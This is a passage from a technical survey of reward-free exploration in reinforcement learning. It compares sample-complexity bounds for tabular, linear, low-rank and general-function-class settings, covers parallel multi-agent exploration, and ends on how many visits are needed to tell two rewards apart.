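The lower bound applies even to algorithms that succeed only half the time and to those whose policies can depend on everything that has happened so far in the episode. But it assumes that the person setting the reward can choose among exponentially many rewards.

### Transitions that change from step to step

This construction uses the same transition probabilities at every step, while most of the algorithms allow them to change during the episode. Ménard, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues (2020) suggested in *Fast active learning for pure exploration in reinforcement learning* that the more general setting should require another factor of H in the number of episodes. Ridel and Cohen attribute the same conjecture to *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2023).

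Ridel and Cohen proved it by changing Jin and colleagues' tree in two ways. The agent may now wait at the top before it starts down, and the probabilities at each leaf are different at every step. The moment the agent leaves the top determines when it reaches a leaf, so each episode informs it about one leaf at one step. The reward pays the agent to wait until a chosen step and then go to a chosen leaf, and leaving at any other time costs at least 1. With H/4 possible departure times, the agent faces about nH/4 separate problems instead of n, and the bound rises to

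$$\frac{H^3S^2A}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

Ridel and Cohen say that, to their knowledge, this is the first tight lower bound for the setting. However, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli had already published a bound of the same order for step-dependent transitions in *How to Scale Inverse RL to Large State Spaces?* (2024), as a by-product of work on inferring rewards from behaviour. Both papers deserve credit for the result.

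The H² bound of Jin and colleagues still applies when the transitions are the same at every step. According to Ridel and Cohen, the algorithm in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* matches this bound once the algorithm's result is converted to rewards of up to 1 per step.

### Exploring where the model could be most wrong

The first algorithm of Jin and colleagues needs on the order of $H^5S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ episodes for recording data, a factor of H² above the lower bound. Kaufmann and colleagues removed one factor of H by dropping the separate targets. Their agent maintains a number $E_h(s,a)$ for each state, action and step. It is an upper limit on the error in the return that the model predicts from there onwards, for any policy and any reward. If the agent has tried action a in state s at step h a total of m times, then in slightly simplified form

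$$E_h(s,a)=\min\Bigl(H,\; H\sqrt{\tfrac{2\beta}{m}}+\sum_{s'}\hat P_h(s'\mid s,a)\,\max_b E_{h+1}(s',b)\Bigr).$$

The square root is the possible error from this one transition. The sum is the possible error over the rest of the episode if the agent keeps heading for the places where the limit is largest. The factor β grows with log(1/p) and with S times a logarithm of m. This factor of S makes the limit hold for all the rewards that might come later.

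In every state the agent takes the action with the largest E. A rarely tried state-action pair has a large E, which also raises the E of pairs leading to it, so the agent plans several steps ahead to reach it. Exploration ends when the limit at the starting state falls to ε/2. The model's value for every policy is then within ε/2 of the true value under any reward, so the best policy in the model has a true value within ε of the best achievable in the environment.

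Kaufmann and colleagues prove that their method for reward-free exploration takes on the order of $H^4S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. The method is close to one that Fiechter proposed in 1994 for learning with a single reward. It avoids the many episodes needed to practise for each target.

They also tried it on a simulated chain of 31 states. The agent starts in the middle and moves left or right for 20 steps. Each move goes the wrong way with probability 0.1. Random movement did not reach the ends of the chain. The reward-free agent explored all of it, and its model predicted the best return almost as accurately as a model built from equal numbers of samples of every state-action pair, which would require a simulator that can start from any state. The reward was at the right-hand end, and an agent that could see it spent most of its time on that side and needed far fewer episodes to reach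 a given accuracy. Kaufmann and colleagues left the algorithm of Jin and colleagues out of the comparison because its required settings are known only up to unspecified constants.

### Why a faster-shrinking bonus saves a factor of H

Kaufmann and colleagues add up H errors, one for each step, and allow each to be as large as $H/\sqrt{m}$. The sum is then at most $H^2/\sqrt{m}$, so getting it below ε takes m of order $H^4/\varepsilon^2$. This bound is looser than necessary because the return cannot be highly uncertain at every step of the same episode.

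A return between 0 and H has a variance of at most H². Each step contributes part of the uncertainty about the final return, and a standard identity shows that the average contributions of all the steps add up to no more than the total variance. Let $\sigma_h^2$ be the contribution of step h. The error at that step is then about $\sigma_h/\sqrt{m_h}$, where $m_h$ is the number of tries behind the estimate, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

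$$\sum_h \frac{\sigma_h}{\sqrt{m_h}} \;\le\; \sqrt{\sum_h \sigma_h^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_h \frac{1}{m_h}} \;\le\; H\sqrt{\sum_h \frac{1}{m_h}}.$$

If every $m_h$ equals m, the right side is $H^{3/2}/\sqrt{m}$, and m only has to be of order $H^3/\varepsilon^2$.

Earlier algorithms with access to the reward used this argument. An agent exploring without a reward cannot estimate the variances, because they depend on the reward. Ménard and colleagues therefore replace the sum of the variances with its upper bound H², which holds for any reward. The remaining factor depends only on how often the agent has tried each action, so the agent can choose actions that reduce it. This factor is a sum of terms of the form 1/m, so the algorithm's exploration bonus shrinks like 1/m instead of the usual $1/\sqrt{m}$. The algorithm takes a square root only once, when it converts the total into a bound on the error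 at the start of the episode.

A bonus of 1/m also makes the agent turn to other actions and states sooner than a bonus of $1/\sqrt{m}$, because it shrinks faster. After 100 tries, the 1/m bonus is a hundredth of what it was after the first try, while the $1/\sqrt{m}$ bonus is a tenth.

Their algorithm needs on the order of

$$\frac{H^3SA}{\varepsilon^2}\Bigl(\log\frac1p + S\Bigr)$$

episodes, which matches the lower bound. The bracket separates the cost of reliability from the cost of covering all rewards. With 100 states and p = 0.1, the logarithm is only 2.3 and S makes up nearly all of the bracket.

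The improvement in H comes with much larger constants. In the earlier example of 100 states, 4 actions, 20 steps and ε = 0.2, with p = 0.1, the theorem of Kaufmann and colleagues guarantees success within about 9 × 10^15 episodes, and that of Ménard and colleagues within about 3 × 10^19, with all constants and logarithms included. Neither paper shows that its algorithm needs that many, but the orders alone are not enough to determine which would finish first on a problem of this size.

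### One policy that covers everything

Another way to get good coverage starts from the single ideal policy described earlier, whose occupancy measure $q^*$ maximizes the log barrier, the sum of $\log q_h(s,a)$. For every policy π, the ratios $q^\pi_h(s,a)/q^*_h(s,a)$ add up to at most SAH, the number of combinations of state, action and step.

A two-step example shows what such a policy does. The agent first goes left, into a single state, or right, into one of three states with equal probability. Each of these four states has two actions. This gives two combinations of state, action and step at the first step and eight at the second. If the agent goes right with probability x and picks its second action evenly, seven of the ten occupancies are proportional to x and the other three to 1 − x. The sum of the logarithms of all ten is largest at x = 0.7, so the agent should go right 70% of the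 time. A policy that always goes left has ratios 1/0.3 at the first step and 1/0.15 at the second, which sum to 10. The ratios for a policy that always goes right also sum to 10, so neither side is neglected.

Ridel and Cohen use the limit on this sum to sketch how much data exploration needs. After N episodes of the ideal policy, the dataset contains about $Nq^*_h(s,a)$ samples of each pair, and the model's error there is proportional to one over the square root of that number. Weighting the errors by how often π visits each pair, and using Cauchy–Schwarz again, gives

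$$\sum_{h,s,a}\frac{q^\pi_h(s,a)}{\sqrt{N q^*_h(s,a)}} \;\le\; \sqrt{\sum_{h,s,a} q^\pi_h(s,a)}\,\sqrt{\frac1N\sum_{h,s,a}\frac{q^\pi_h(s,a)}{q^*_h(s,a)}} \;\le\; \sqrt{H}\,\sqrt{\frac{SAH}{N}}.$$

The sketch leaves out the size of future returns and the extra samples that arbitrary rewards require. But it shows that covering the whole environment contributes only one factor of S to the number of episodes.

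The agent cannot compute $q^*$ at the start, because that requires the transition probabilities. According to Ridel and Cohen, Li and colleagues approach it through many rounds of optimization, each with its own learning run, and the repeated runs are expensive. Ridel and Cohen use one run of an online learning algorithm, a type of algorithm that copes with a reward that changes after every episode. Before each episode, they set the reward of a pair at a given step to

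$$\frac{1}{c+m},$$

where m is the number of times the agent has visited that pair at that step and c is a constant. A neglected pair keeps a high reward, and each visit lowers it. At the end, the exploration policy is the average of all the policies the agent has followed.

The proof compares the agent's total reward with the total that a fixed policy π would have collected. Repeated visits to one pair give rewards of 1/c, then 1/(c + 1), then 1/(c + 2), and their sum grows only logarithmically with the number of visits. The agent's total reward over T episodes is therefore at most of order SAH log T. If π visits some pairs much more often than the agent did, it would have collected a large total, because the rewards at those pairs stayed high. Ridel and Cohen show that this total would be at least 2/5 of the sum of π's occupancy ratios over all pairs that the agent visited reasonably often.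 But an online learning algorithm guarantees that no fixed policy would have collected much more than the agent did, so the sum of ratios is also of order SAH, up to logarithms. A similar comparison shows that no policy reaches the remaining pairs often, so they can add little to the error.

The run takes on the order of $S^2AH^4/\varepsilon$ episodes. In the example with 100 states, this is 32 billion, ignoring constants and logarithms, compared with 2.6 × 10^18 for the separate targets of Jin and colleagues.

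### When the possible rewards are fixed in advance

In reward-agnostic exploration, a designer fixes a list of k rewards before the agent collects any data, and the agent explores without seeing them. Zhang, Ma and Singla (2020) gave an algorithm that takes on the order of $H^5SA/\varepsilon^2$ episodes when k is moderate. Li and colleagues reduced the leading term to $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$. Domingues, Ménard and colleagues proved in 2021 that no algorithm can do better, even for one known reward.

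The saving comes from how a planner uses the data. It works backwards from the last step, so the future values it needs at step h depend on the reward and on data about later steps. Li and colleagues' planning method selects the samples so that those from different steps are independent. For a fixed reward, the future values are then a list of S numbers independent of the errors at step h. The agent only has to estimate their average, and the accuracy of that estimate does not depend on the number of possible outcomes.

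For k rewards, the agent must estimate k averages accurately at once, which raises the number of samples needed only by a factor of order log k. For a thousand rewards, log k is about 7. For log k to reach 100, the number of states in the example, there would have to be about 10^43 rewards. The full reward-free guarantee must cover that many cases because a reward chosen after seeing the data can be tailored to the model's errors.

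The planner must also avoid needing accurate estimates for every policy. Jin and colleagues guarded against overestimated policies by requiring the model to be accurate for all policies at once, which brings back the factor of S when there are enough policies to consider. Li and colleagues instead subtract a penalty from the estimated value of each action, with a larger penalty where there are fewer data. With high probability, the estimated value of the chosen policy is then no higher than its true value. The chosen policy can then fall short of the best one only if the planner underestimates the best one, so the data have to be good enough only for the best policy.

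In the example, with S = 100, A = 4, H = 20 and ε = 0.2, $H^3S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ is 8 billion episodes and $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$ is 80 million. The last column of the table lists these figures, which leave out constants and logarithms, beside the full bounds, which include the terms that matter less as ε shrinks.

| Result | Later rewards | Order of the number of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
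| Jin and colleagues | any | $H^5S^2A/\varepsilon^2 + H^7S^4A/\varepsilon$ | 2.6 × 10^18 |
| Kaufmann and colleagues | any | $H^4S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ | 160 billion |
| Ridel and Cohen | any | $H^3S^2A/\varepsilon^2 + H^4S^2A/\varepsilon$ | 40 billion |
| Ménard and colleagues | any | $H^3S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ | 8 billion |
| Lower bound | any | $H^3S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ | 8 billion |
| Li and colleagues | fixed list | $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2 + H^6S^4A^4/\varepsilon$ | 8.2 × 10^18 |
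| Zhang, Ma and Singla | fixed list | $H^5SA/\varepsilon^2$ | 32 billion |
| Ridel and Cohen | fixed list | $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2 + H^4S^2A/\varepsilon$ | 32 billion |
| Lower bound | one, known | $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$ | 80 million |

At this accuracy, none of the algorithms for a fixed list of rewards comes near 80 million episodes. The smallest bound for such a list is the 8 billion of Ménard and colleagues, whose algorithm prepares for every reward and therefore for those on the list. In the bound of Li and colleagues, the second term is larger than the first unless ε is below about 2 × 10^−12. For Ridel and Cohen's algorithm the threshold is 0.0005, which is a big improvement but still a much finer accuracy than most designers would ask for.

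Fixing the list in advance reduces the number of episodes by a larger factor as ε shrinks. At ε = 0.01, Ridel and Cohen's bound is about 670 billion episodes, compared with 3.2 trillion for Ménard and colleagues' reward-free algorithm, a saving of a factor of about 5. The full factor of 100 requires a far smaller ε. Ridel and Cohen acknowledge that a gap remains between their bound and the lower bound at low accuracy.

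### Environments that are easier than the worst case

These rates all describe the hardest environment with given S, A and H. Al-Marjani and colleagues instead study how many episodes exploration takes in a particular environment. In their problem, called active coverage, the agent must take each action $a$ in each state $s$ at each step $h$ at least a specified number of times, $c_h(s,a)$, in as few episodes as possible.

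As before, the slowest pair determines the total. If the agent's policies have an average occupancy of q, this is the pair with the largest ratio $c_h(s,a)/q_h(s,a)$. The agent can choose its policies to make that largest ratio as small as possible, which gives

$$\varphi(c)=\min_q\,\max_{h,s,a}\frac{c_h(s,a)}{q_h(s,a)}.$$

Al-Marjani and colleagues prove a lower bound of this form. It depends on the environment through the occupancies that the transitions allow.

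Their algorithm, CovGame, nearly achieves it by treating exploration as a game between two players. One player puts weight on the pairs furthest below their required counts, and the other chooses a policy that visits the heavily weighted pairs as often as possible. Over the rounds, the weights shift towards pairs the policies have visited too rarely, and the mixture of policies approaches the best mixture for the given requirements.

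A natural requirement for reward-free exploration is to visit each state-action pair in proportion to $\lambda_h(s)$, the highest probability with which any policy can reach state $s$ at step $h$. Setting $c_h(s,a)=\lambda_h(s)$ makes φ the smallest coverage ratio any exploration policy can achieve. Three environments with 100 states, 4 actions and 20 steps show how much φ can vary.

- The next state is uniformly random whatever the agent does. Every state then has λ = 1/100, and choosing actions at random gives every pair an occupancy of 1/400. The ratio is 4.
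- The agent can move to any state it likes at every step. Every state has λ = 1, but the 400 pairs at each step must share the agent's visits. The ratio is 400.
- The agent waits at the start and can visit one state, at one step of its choice, in each episode. All 8,000 combinations of state, action and step must now share a single visit, so the ratio is about 8,000.

Worst-case bounds must hold in environments like the last one, which resembles the one in Ridel and Cohen's lower bound. In the first environment, an agent needs about 2,000 times fewer episodes for the same coverage. Al-Marjani and colleagues use CovGame to build a reward-free algorithm that benefits from such differences, and they prove that it needs fewer episodes than the worst-case rate in some easily explored environments.

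The other factor of S can shrink as well. It arises when a state has about S possible successors, and many environments have no such states. In a fixed maze of 169 squares, a move can only take the mouse to a neighbouring square or leave it where it is, so each state has at most five successors. Even if the moves were unreliable, the mouse would have to estimate at most five probabilities for each move from each square, and the number of samples needed for a given accuracy would grow with 5 instead of 169.

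## Guarantees when the states are too many to count

A fixed maze of 169 squares fits in a table, but most environments do not. An agent that sees a black-and-white image of 20 by 20 pixels has 2^400 possible states, or about 10^120, so a number of episodes that grows with S² exceeds 10^240. Text allows even more states, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words can form 10^400 different passages of 100 words. The agent will never see most of these states and will rarely see any state twice, so it learns almost nothing by counting visits to each one.

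No algorithm can avoid this in arbitrary environments, because the lower bound for reward-free exploration also grows with S². Doing better requires an assumption about how states resemble one another, so that what the agent learns in one state applies to others.

### Covering directions instead of states

The simplest assumption uses features, a list of d numbers φ(s,a) that describes each action in each state. Wang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, extended reward-free exploration to linear MDPs, where both transitions and rewards are linear in the features:

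$$P_h(s' \mid s,a)=\varphi(s,a)\cdot\psi_h(s'), \qquad r_h(s,a)=\varphi(s,a)\cdot\theta_h.$$

The agent knows φ from the start, but not the vectors $\psi_h(s')$ and $\theta_h$.

If, for example, the features are never negative and add up to 1, every action is a known blend of d basic moves with unknown outcomes. An action with features (0.8, 0.2) has the outcome of the first move with probability 0.8 and of the second with probability 0.2. For any way of assigning values to the next states, the expected value after this action is $0.8v_1+0.2v_2$, where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the average values after the two basic moves. However large S is, the agent only has to estimate d such averages at each step, not the probability of each of the 10^120 pictures a move may lead to.

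Good coverage now means having data in every direction of the feature space. The agent keeps a matrix for each step,

$$\Lambda_h = I+\sum \varphi(s,a)\,\varphi(s,a)^\top,$$

where the sum runs over the actions it has recorded at that step. Its uncertainty about a state-action pair is proportional to $\sqrt{\varphi(s,a)^\top\Lambda_h^{-1}\varphi(s,a)}$. Suppose d = 2 and the agent has tried an action with features (1, 0) a hundred times. The square root is 0.1 for that action and 1 for an action with features (0, 1). After a hundred tries of the second action as well, it is 0.07 for an action with features (0.5, 0.5), even if the agent has never taken that action or seen the state in which it is available.

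Tabular environments are the special case in which each state-action pair has its own feature. Then d = SA, and the square root for a pair tried m times is $1/\sqrt{1+m}$, which depends only on that count.

### Uncertainty as the reward

Wang and colleagues' agent explores by rewarding itself for visiting pairs it is uncertain about. Before each episode it computes

$$u_h(s,a)=\min\Bigl(\beta\sqrt{\varphi(s,a)^\top\Lambda_h^{-1}\varphi(s,a)},\;H\Bigr),$$

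with β of order dH, and sets the reward to $u_h(s,a)/H$, which lies between 0 and 1. It then plans backwards from the last step. At each step it fits a linear function of the features to the values it has predicted for the next states in its data, and adds the reward. It also adds $u_h$ itself, as an optimistic bonus like EULER's. It follows the actions with the highest totals for one episode, updates the matrices and starts again. When the real reward arrives, the agent does the same planning once more with that reward in place of the artificial one.

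The proof bounds how much of the artificial reward is left to collect. Over K episodes, the agent's optimistic predictions of its own return add up to at most the order of $\sqrt{d^3H^4K}$, because each visit to an uncertain direction reduces the uncertainty there. The average prediction is therefore of order $\sqrt{d^3H^4/K}$. Uncertainty never rises as data accumulate, so with the final dataset no policy can expect to collect more than about this average. The error of a plan for any later reward is at most of the order of the total of $u_h$ along its path. This is H times the artificial reward, or $\sqrt{d^3H^6/K}$, so the number of episodes that suffices is of order

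$$\frac{d^3H^6}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

With 10 features, 20 steps and ε = 0.2, this comes to 1.6 × 10^12, ignoring constants and logarithms. This number is large but the same for a thousand states as for 10^120. The guarantee holds for any number of later rewards if they are all linear in the features.

### When only the best values are linear

A linear MDP is a strong assumption, since the features must capture where every action leads. It makes every policy's value function linear in the features. A weaker assumption requires this only of the optimal value function $Q^*_h(s,a)$, the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Wang and colleagues proved that this weaker assumption is not enough for efficient reward-free exploration. Without a reward, any algorithm needs on the order of $2^H$ episodes in some environments, even if they are deterministic and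 d is only polynomial in H.

Their environment is a tree with two actions, in which every sequence of actions leads to a different state. The tree has $2^{H-2}$ state-action pairs near the bottom. One, picked at random, leads to a gate, and the rest lead to a dead end. At the gate, one of the two actions, chosen beforehand by a coin toss, leads to a goal.

The agent sees nothing unusual until it reaches the gate. If it explores for $2^H/100$ episodes, or about 11 trillion for H = 50, it has a 4% chance of getting there. The agent then receives the reward, which gives 0.5 for reaching the goal and small amounts along the way that show the entire path to the gate. But the reward is the same whichever action works at the gate, so an agent that has never been there must guess. The overall success rate is therefore only about 52%.

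The features do not help because they are nearly perpendicular. A space of d dimensions has only d exactly perpendicular directions, but it can have exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones, enough to give each pair in the tree its own. Wang and colleagues choose the small rewards so that $Q^*$ is exactly linear in these features, with a value of 0.5 along the right path and close to 0 elsewhere. Linearity of $Q^*$ relates the features to the reward and the transitions jointly, so before the reward arrives, the agent cannot use it to predict where an untried action leads. In a linear MDP, the features determine the transitions without the reward.

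Wen and Van Roy showed in 2013 that an agent with access to the reward needs only polynomially many episodes when the environment is deterministic and $Q^*$ is linear. Wang and colleagues prove that a polynomial number is also enough without the reward if the agent has a simulator that can start from any state. In the tree, the agent could use the simulator to try both actions at the gate.

### Why knowing the reward no longer helps

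In tabular environments, an agent that knows the reward needs about S times fewer episodes than one that must prepare for every reward. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues, 2022) proved that linear MDPs have no such gap in their dependence on d. The number of episodes its algorithm needs to prepare for every linear reward has a leading term of order $d^2H^5/\varepsilon^2$, and an agent that knows the reward still needs on the order of $d^2H^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes in the worst case.

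The lower bound comes from a problem with a single choice. The agent picks a direction φ of length 1 and succeeds with probability $1/2+\varphi\cdot\theta$. Each of the d coordinates of θ is plus or minus a number of order $\varepsilon/\sqrt d$, and the agent must get most of the signs right to choose well. Because φ's fixed length is divided among the d coordinates, one try gives information of order only $\varepsilon^2/d$ about all the signs together. Learning d signs therefore takes on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ tries. Wagenmaker and colleagues build this problem into a linear MDP whose reward the agent knows, and longer episodes add the factor H².

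The gap closes because learning with a known reward is harder in a linear MDP than in a tabular one. In the tabular case, the agent compares a few actions in each state and needs only the average value of what follows each action. A linear MDP can offer actions in every direction, and the best one depends on all d unknown coordinates. Preparing for other rewards adds little to this difficulty. The tabular proof had to hold for every assignment of values to S states, which added a factor of S. A linear reward is a list of d numbers, so covering all such rewards adds a term of order d, and the error bound for a single reward already contains a term of that order.

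A tabular MDP has $d = SA$, so $d^2 = S^2A^2$, which is larger than either tabular rate. The worst linear MDPs are harder than any tabular MDP with the same number of features, so the linear result does not contradict the tabular one.

Wagenmaker and colleagues get from d³ to d² by exploring one step of the episode at a time and sorting the feature directions by how easily any policy can reach them. Group i contains directions that no policy reaches with probability above $2^{1-i}$. The permitted uncertainty doubles from each group to the next, because an error matters half as much in a direction that policies reach half as often. Doubling the permitted uncertainty cuts the number of samples needed to a quarter, but each sample takes twice as many episodes to collect, so each group needs half as many episodes as the previous one. Jin and colleagues applied the same principle by letting the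 agent collect less data from states that are hard to reach.

Their full bound has another term, of order $d^{9/2}H^6/\varepsilon$. In the example with 10 features, the leading term is 8 billion episodes, but the other term is 10^13, more than Wang and colleagues' entire bound. The newer bound is the smaller of the two when ε is below about 0.03. There is also a gap between H⁵ and H², which Wagenmaker and colleagues expect better proofs would narrow from both sides.

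In a linear mixture MDP, the true transition probabilities are a weighted sum of those in d known models, and the agent does not know the weights. *Reward-Free Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Zhang, Zhou and Gu, 2021) gives algorithms that need on the order of $H^5d^2/\varepsilon^2$ or $H^4d(H+d)/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, and a lower bound of order $H^2d/\varepsilon^2$. The reward given later need not be linear, because the agent only has to learn the weights to know the transitions. During exploration the agent does not know which states will be valuable, so it sets its exploration reward using the assignment of values to next states that makes its uncertainty largest.

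### Features the agent has to learn

When the observations are pictures, nobody can write down features that make the transitions linear. A low-rank MDP has the same form as a linear MDP, but the agent must learn the features φ. The block MDP is a simple kind of low-rank MDP in which every observation comes from one of a limited number of hidden states, as when many different photographs show the same room.

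In *Improved Sample Complexity for Reward-free Reinforcement Learning under Low-rank MDPs*, Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2023) assume that the number of actions A is finite and that the agent has a set of candidate models that includes the true one. The agent follows its current exploration policy to just before the step it is studying, then takes two random actions. It picks the candidate that makes all the transitions recorded so far most probable. It uses this candidate's features to compute an uncertainty like that of Wang and colleagues, and its next policy is the one that collects the most uncertainty in the learned model. Exploration stops when no policy can collect more than a small amount. Cheng and colleagues show that the total uncertainty over an episode limits the model's error, although the uncertainty at a single state-action pair may be misleading because the features may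 still be wrong.

If the rewards in an episode add up to at most 1, the agent needs on the order of

$$\frac{H^3d^2A(d^2+A)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes. With 10 features, 4 actions, 20 steps and ε = 0.2, this is about 8 billion. The first algorithm for the problem, which Agarwal and colleagues published in 2020, had a bound of order $H^{22}A^9d^7/\varepsilon^{10}$, or about 10^48.

Cheng and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order $HdA/\varepsilon^2$. The bound includes the number of actions, $A$, because an agent that doesn't know the features can't tell which combination of earlier actions a new one corresponds to, so it has to try them all. If it knew the features, it could work out the effect of every action from about $d$ independent ones.

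This method has to estimate the probability of every possible next observation, which is hard when the observations are images. In *Model-free Representation Learning and Exploration in Low-rank MDPs*, Modi, Chen and colleagues (2021) had found a way to learn features without modelling the full dynamics, but their guarantee requires that the agent can reach every state with at least some minimum probability.

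### General classes of functions

A neural network is not linear in any fixed list of features. *On the Statistical Efficiency of Reward-Free Exploration in Non-Linear RL* (Chen, Modi and colleagues, 2022) allows any class of value functions that meets three conditions. First, for every reward in a class fixed beforehand, the class must contain the optimal value function minus the immediate reward, which the planner adds. Second, looking one step ahead from any function in the class must give another function in the class. Third, the class must have a small Bellman Eluder dimension, which is roughly the length of the longest series of datasets in which each can reveal an error that none of the earlier ones revealed.

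Their agent explores by setting the reward to zero everywhere. Every policy then earns zero return, so a value function that predicts a positive return must be wrong somewhere. The agent's initial candidates are all the differences between two functions in its class, and it picks the one that predicts the highest return. It acts on that prediction and finds a step where the predicted value differs from the prediction one step later. It stores data from that step and discards every candidate that fails the same check. Exploration ends when the remaining candidate with the highest predicted return passes at every step.

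The stored data also work for a later reward. For any value function that is badly wrong about this reward, Chen and colleagues construct a difference that has the same errors and predicts a large return under zero reward. The agent must have discarded this difference during exploration, and the data it used to do so also rule out the wrong value function.

This takes on the order of $(H^7d_F+H^5d_R)\,d_{BE}^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, where $d_F$ and $d_R$ measure the size of the classes of value functions and rewards, and $d_{BE}$ is the Bellman Eluder dimension. The guarantee does not require that the agent can reach every feature direction, which *Provably Efficient Reward-Agnostic Navigation with Linear Value Iteration* (2020) had assumed. The algorithm proves that this much data is enough, but its computation is generally infeasible. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward-Free Exploration with General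 Function Approximation* (2024) presents a practical algorithm that performs comparably to or better than leading exploration methods.

Chen and colleagues also found a limit to learning features. Suppose that looking one step ahead from any linear value function gives another linear one, which is a weaker assumption than that the MDP is low-rank. If the agent knows the features, a polynomial number of episodes is enough. If it has only a list of candidate features that includes the right ones, no algorithm can guarantee success with a number of samples polynomial in d, H, 1/ε and the logarithm of the list's length, even if the agent knows the reward and has a simulator.

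### Many agents at once

Most of these algorithms choose each policy after seeing the result of the previous episode, so they would have to run billions of episodes one after another. Barnea, Levy and Mansour (2026), in *The Horizon Threshold in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reward-Free Exploration*, studied how much running many agents in parallel can shorten this process. In each learning phase, every agent plays one episode in its own copy of the environment, and the agents pool their data only after the phase ends. The paper's result is for tabular environments.

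They prove that H phases suffice. In phase h, the algorithm learns the transitions at step h. Earlier phases have already produced a model of all the previous steps, which the algorithm uses to compute the policy most likely to reach any given state at step h. It assigns each agent a random state and a random action to try there. It leaves out states whose chance of being reached under the model falls below Jin and colleagues' threshold for significant states.

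The number of agents per phase is polynomial, of order $S^6H^6A/\varepsilon^2$, but very large. In the earlier example with 100 states, it is about 6 × 10^21, compared with 8 billion episodes in total for the best sequential bound. Barnea and colleagues leave open whether parallel exploration has to require so much more data.

With far fewer than H phases, the number of agents must grow exponentially. The proof again uses a combination lock, where any departure from a secret sequence of actions puts an agent out for the rest of the episode. Of m agents that have to guess, about m/A survive the first step, m/A² the second, and so on. One phase therefore uncovers only about $\log_A m$ further actions of the secret sequence. A million agents with four actions to choose from get about ten steps further in each phase. With ρ phases, the required number of agents per phase is at least of order

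$$\frac{A^{(H-1)/\rho}}{\rho}.$$

For A = 4 and H = 20, this is 270 billion agents with one phase, about 260,000 with two and about 40 with five. The change is gradual. Barnea and colleagues point out that H/2 phases are still manageable, because the algorithm can treat two consecutive steps as one step with A² actions.

They also suggest that their strategy may extend to linear MDPs. Qiao and Wang (2022), in *Near-Optimal Deployment Efficiency in Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, had already achieved H rounds in that setting with a different method, using a total number of episodes with a leading term of order $d^2H^5/\varepsilon^2$. They assume that each feature direction can be reached by some policy, and prove that a single mixture of policies can cover all directions at a given step. Exploration therefore needs only one round per step. *Towards Deployment-Efficient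 Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that, up to logarithmic factors, linear MDPs also require on the order of H rounds if each round collects polynomially many samples.

For tabular environments, the leading term of Qiao and Wang's bound is $S^2AH^5/\varepsilon^2$, or about 3 × 10^12 episodes over all 20 rounds in the example. This is far below Barnea and colleagues' figure. But Qiao and Wang's algorithm has to choose from a set of policies whose size can grow exponentially with d², while Barnea and colleagues' newer algorithm needs only ordinary planning.

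### What the features leave out

Apart from the tabular result for many agents, every guarantee in this section depends on features, models or function classes that fit the environment. The linear theorems do not apply to just any features a deep network has learned, and *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* warns that using them this way can create false confidence. The survey proposes testing the features by fitting value functions to data from a random policy. If the errors on fresh data grow with episode length, the features are inadequate.

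The later reward must also belong to the class that the theorem covers. Wang and colleagues require it to be linear in the features, and Chen and colleagues require it to come from the class fixed beforehand. Linear mixture MDPs allow any bounded reward, and Wagenmaker and colleagues remark that their method can handle nonlinear rewards if the planner can look up the reward of every action in every state. Both exceptions still require the right model of the transitions.

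Suppose the features in the mouse's maze describe the walls and the mouse's position but not the cheese. A reward for entering the corner can be linear in these features, but a reward for reaching the cheese cannot, because two states with identical features may differ in whether the mouse has reached the cheese. The mouse could cover every direction of these features without ever seeing a maze where the cheese is away from the corner.

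## Which visits are needed to tell two rewards apart

The algorithms described so far collect data good enough to plan for any reward supplied later. If nobody supplies the reward, the agent has to work it out from what it observes. If it sees a reward at every step, this takes fewer episodes than learning the transitions. When the only evidence is someone's behaviour, even unlimited data from a single environment may not be enough.

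### One difference in one place

Suppose two rewards differ only at one action in one state at one step, and an episode of data includes that action with probability μ. The chance that N independent episodes all miss it is $(1-\mu)^N$, which is at most $e^{-\mu N}$. To bring this chance down to p, the agent needs about

$$N=\frac{\ln(1/p)}{\mu}$$

episodes. In the cheese example, one maze in a thousand has the cheese away from the corner. One episode in such a maze separates the two rewards once the mouse reaches the corner or the cheese, and about 3,000 episodes give a 95% chance of having at least one.

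A single visit is not enough if the rewards are noisy, as when they come from human ratings. Let the observed rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let their averages under the two hypotheses differ by Δ. A simple test is to average the rewards from n visits and see which side of the midpoint the result falls on. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, this test errs with probability at most $e^{-n\Delta^2/2}$. So $2\ln(1/p)/\Delta^2$ visits are enough, which takes about

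$$N=\frac{2\ln(1/p)}{\mu\,\Delta^2}$$

episodes. With a gap of 0.1, a 5% chance of error and μ = 0.001, this means 600 visits and 600,000 episodes.

Some differences between rewards are too small or too rare to matter. If two rewards differ by Δ in one state, and no policy reaches that state with probability above λ, the difference changes any policy's return by at most λΔ. For the same maximum effect on return, a large difference in a rarely reached state takes fewer episodes to detect than a small one in a common state. This is because the required number of episodes grows with $1/(\lambda\Delta^2)$ if the data visit each state at the same fraction of its highest possible rate. For example, a gap of 1 in a state that the agent can reach in at most 1% of episodes can change return by up to 0.01, as can a gap of 0.01 in a state it can always reach, but the smaller gap takes 100 times as many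 episodes to detect.

### All differences at once

Usually nobody knows in advance where two rewards might differ, so the data must cover every place where a difference could affect some policy's return. If the agent explores with Ridel and Cohen's log-barrier policy, the ratios $q^\pi_h(s,a)/\mu_h(s,a)$ sum to at most SAH for any policy π.

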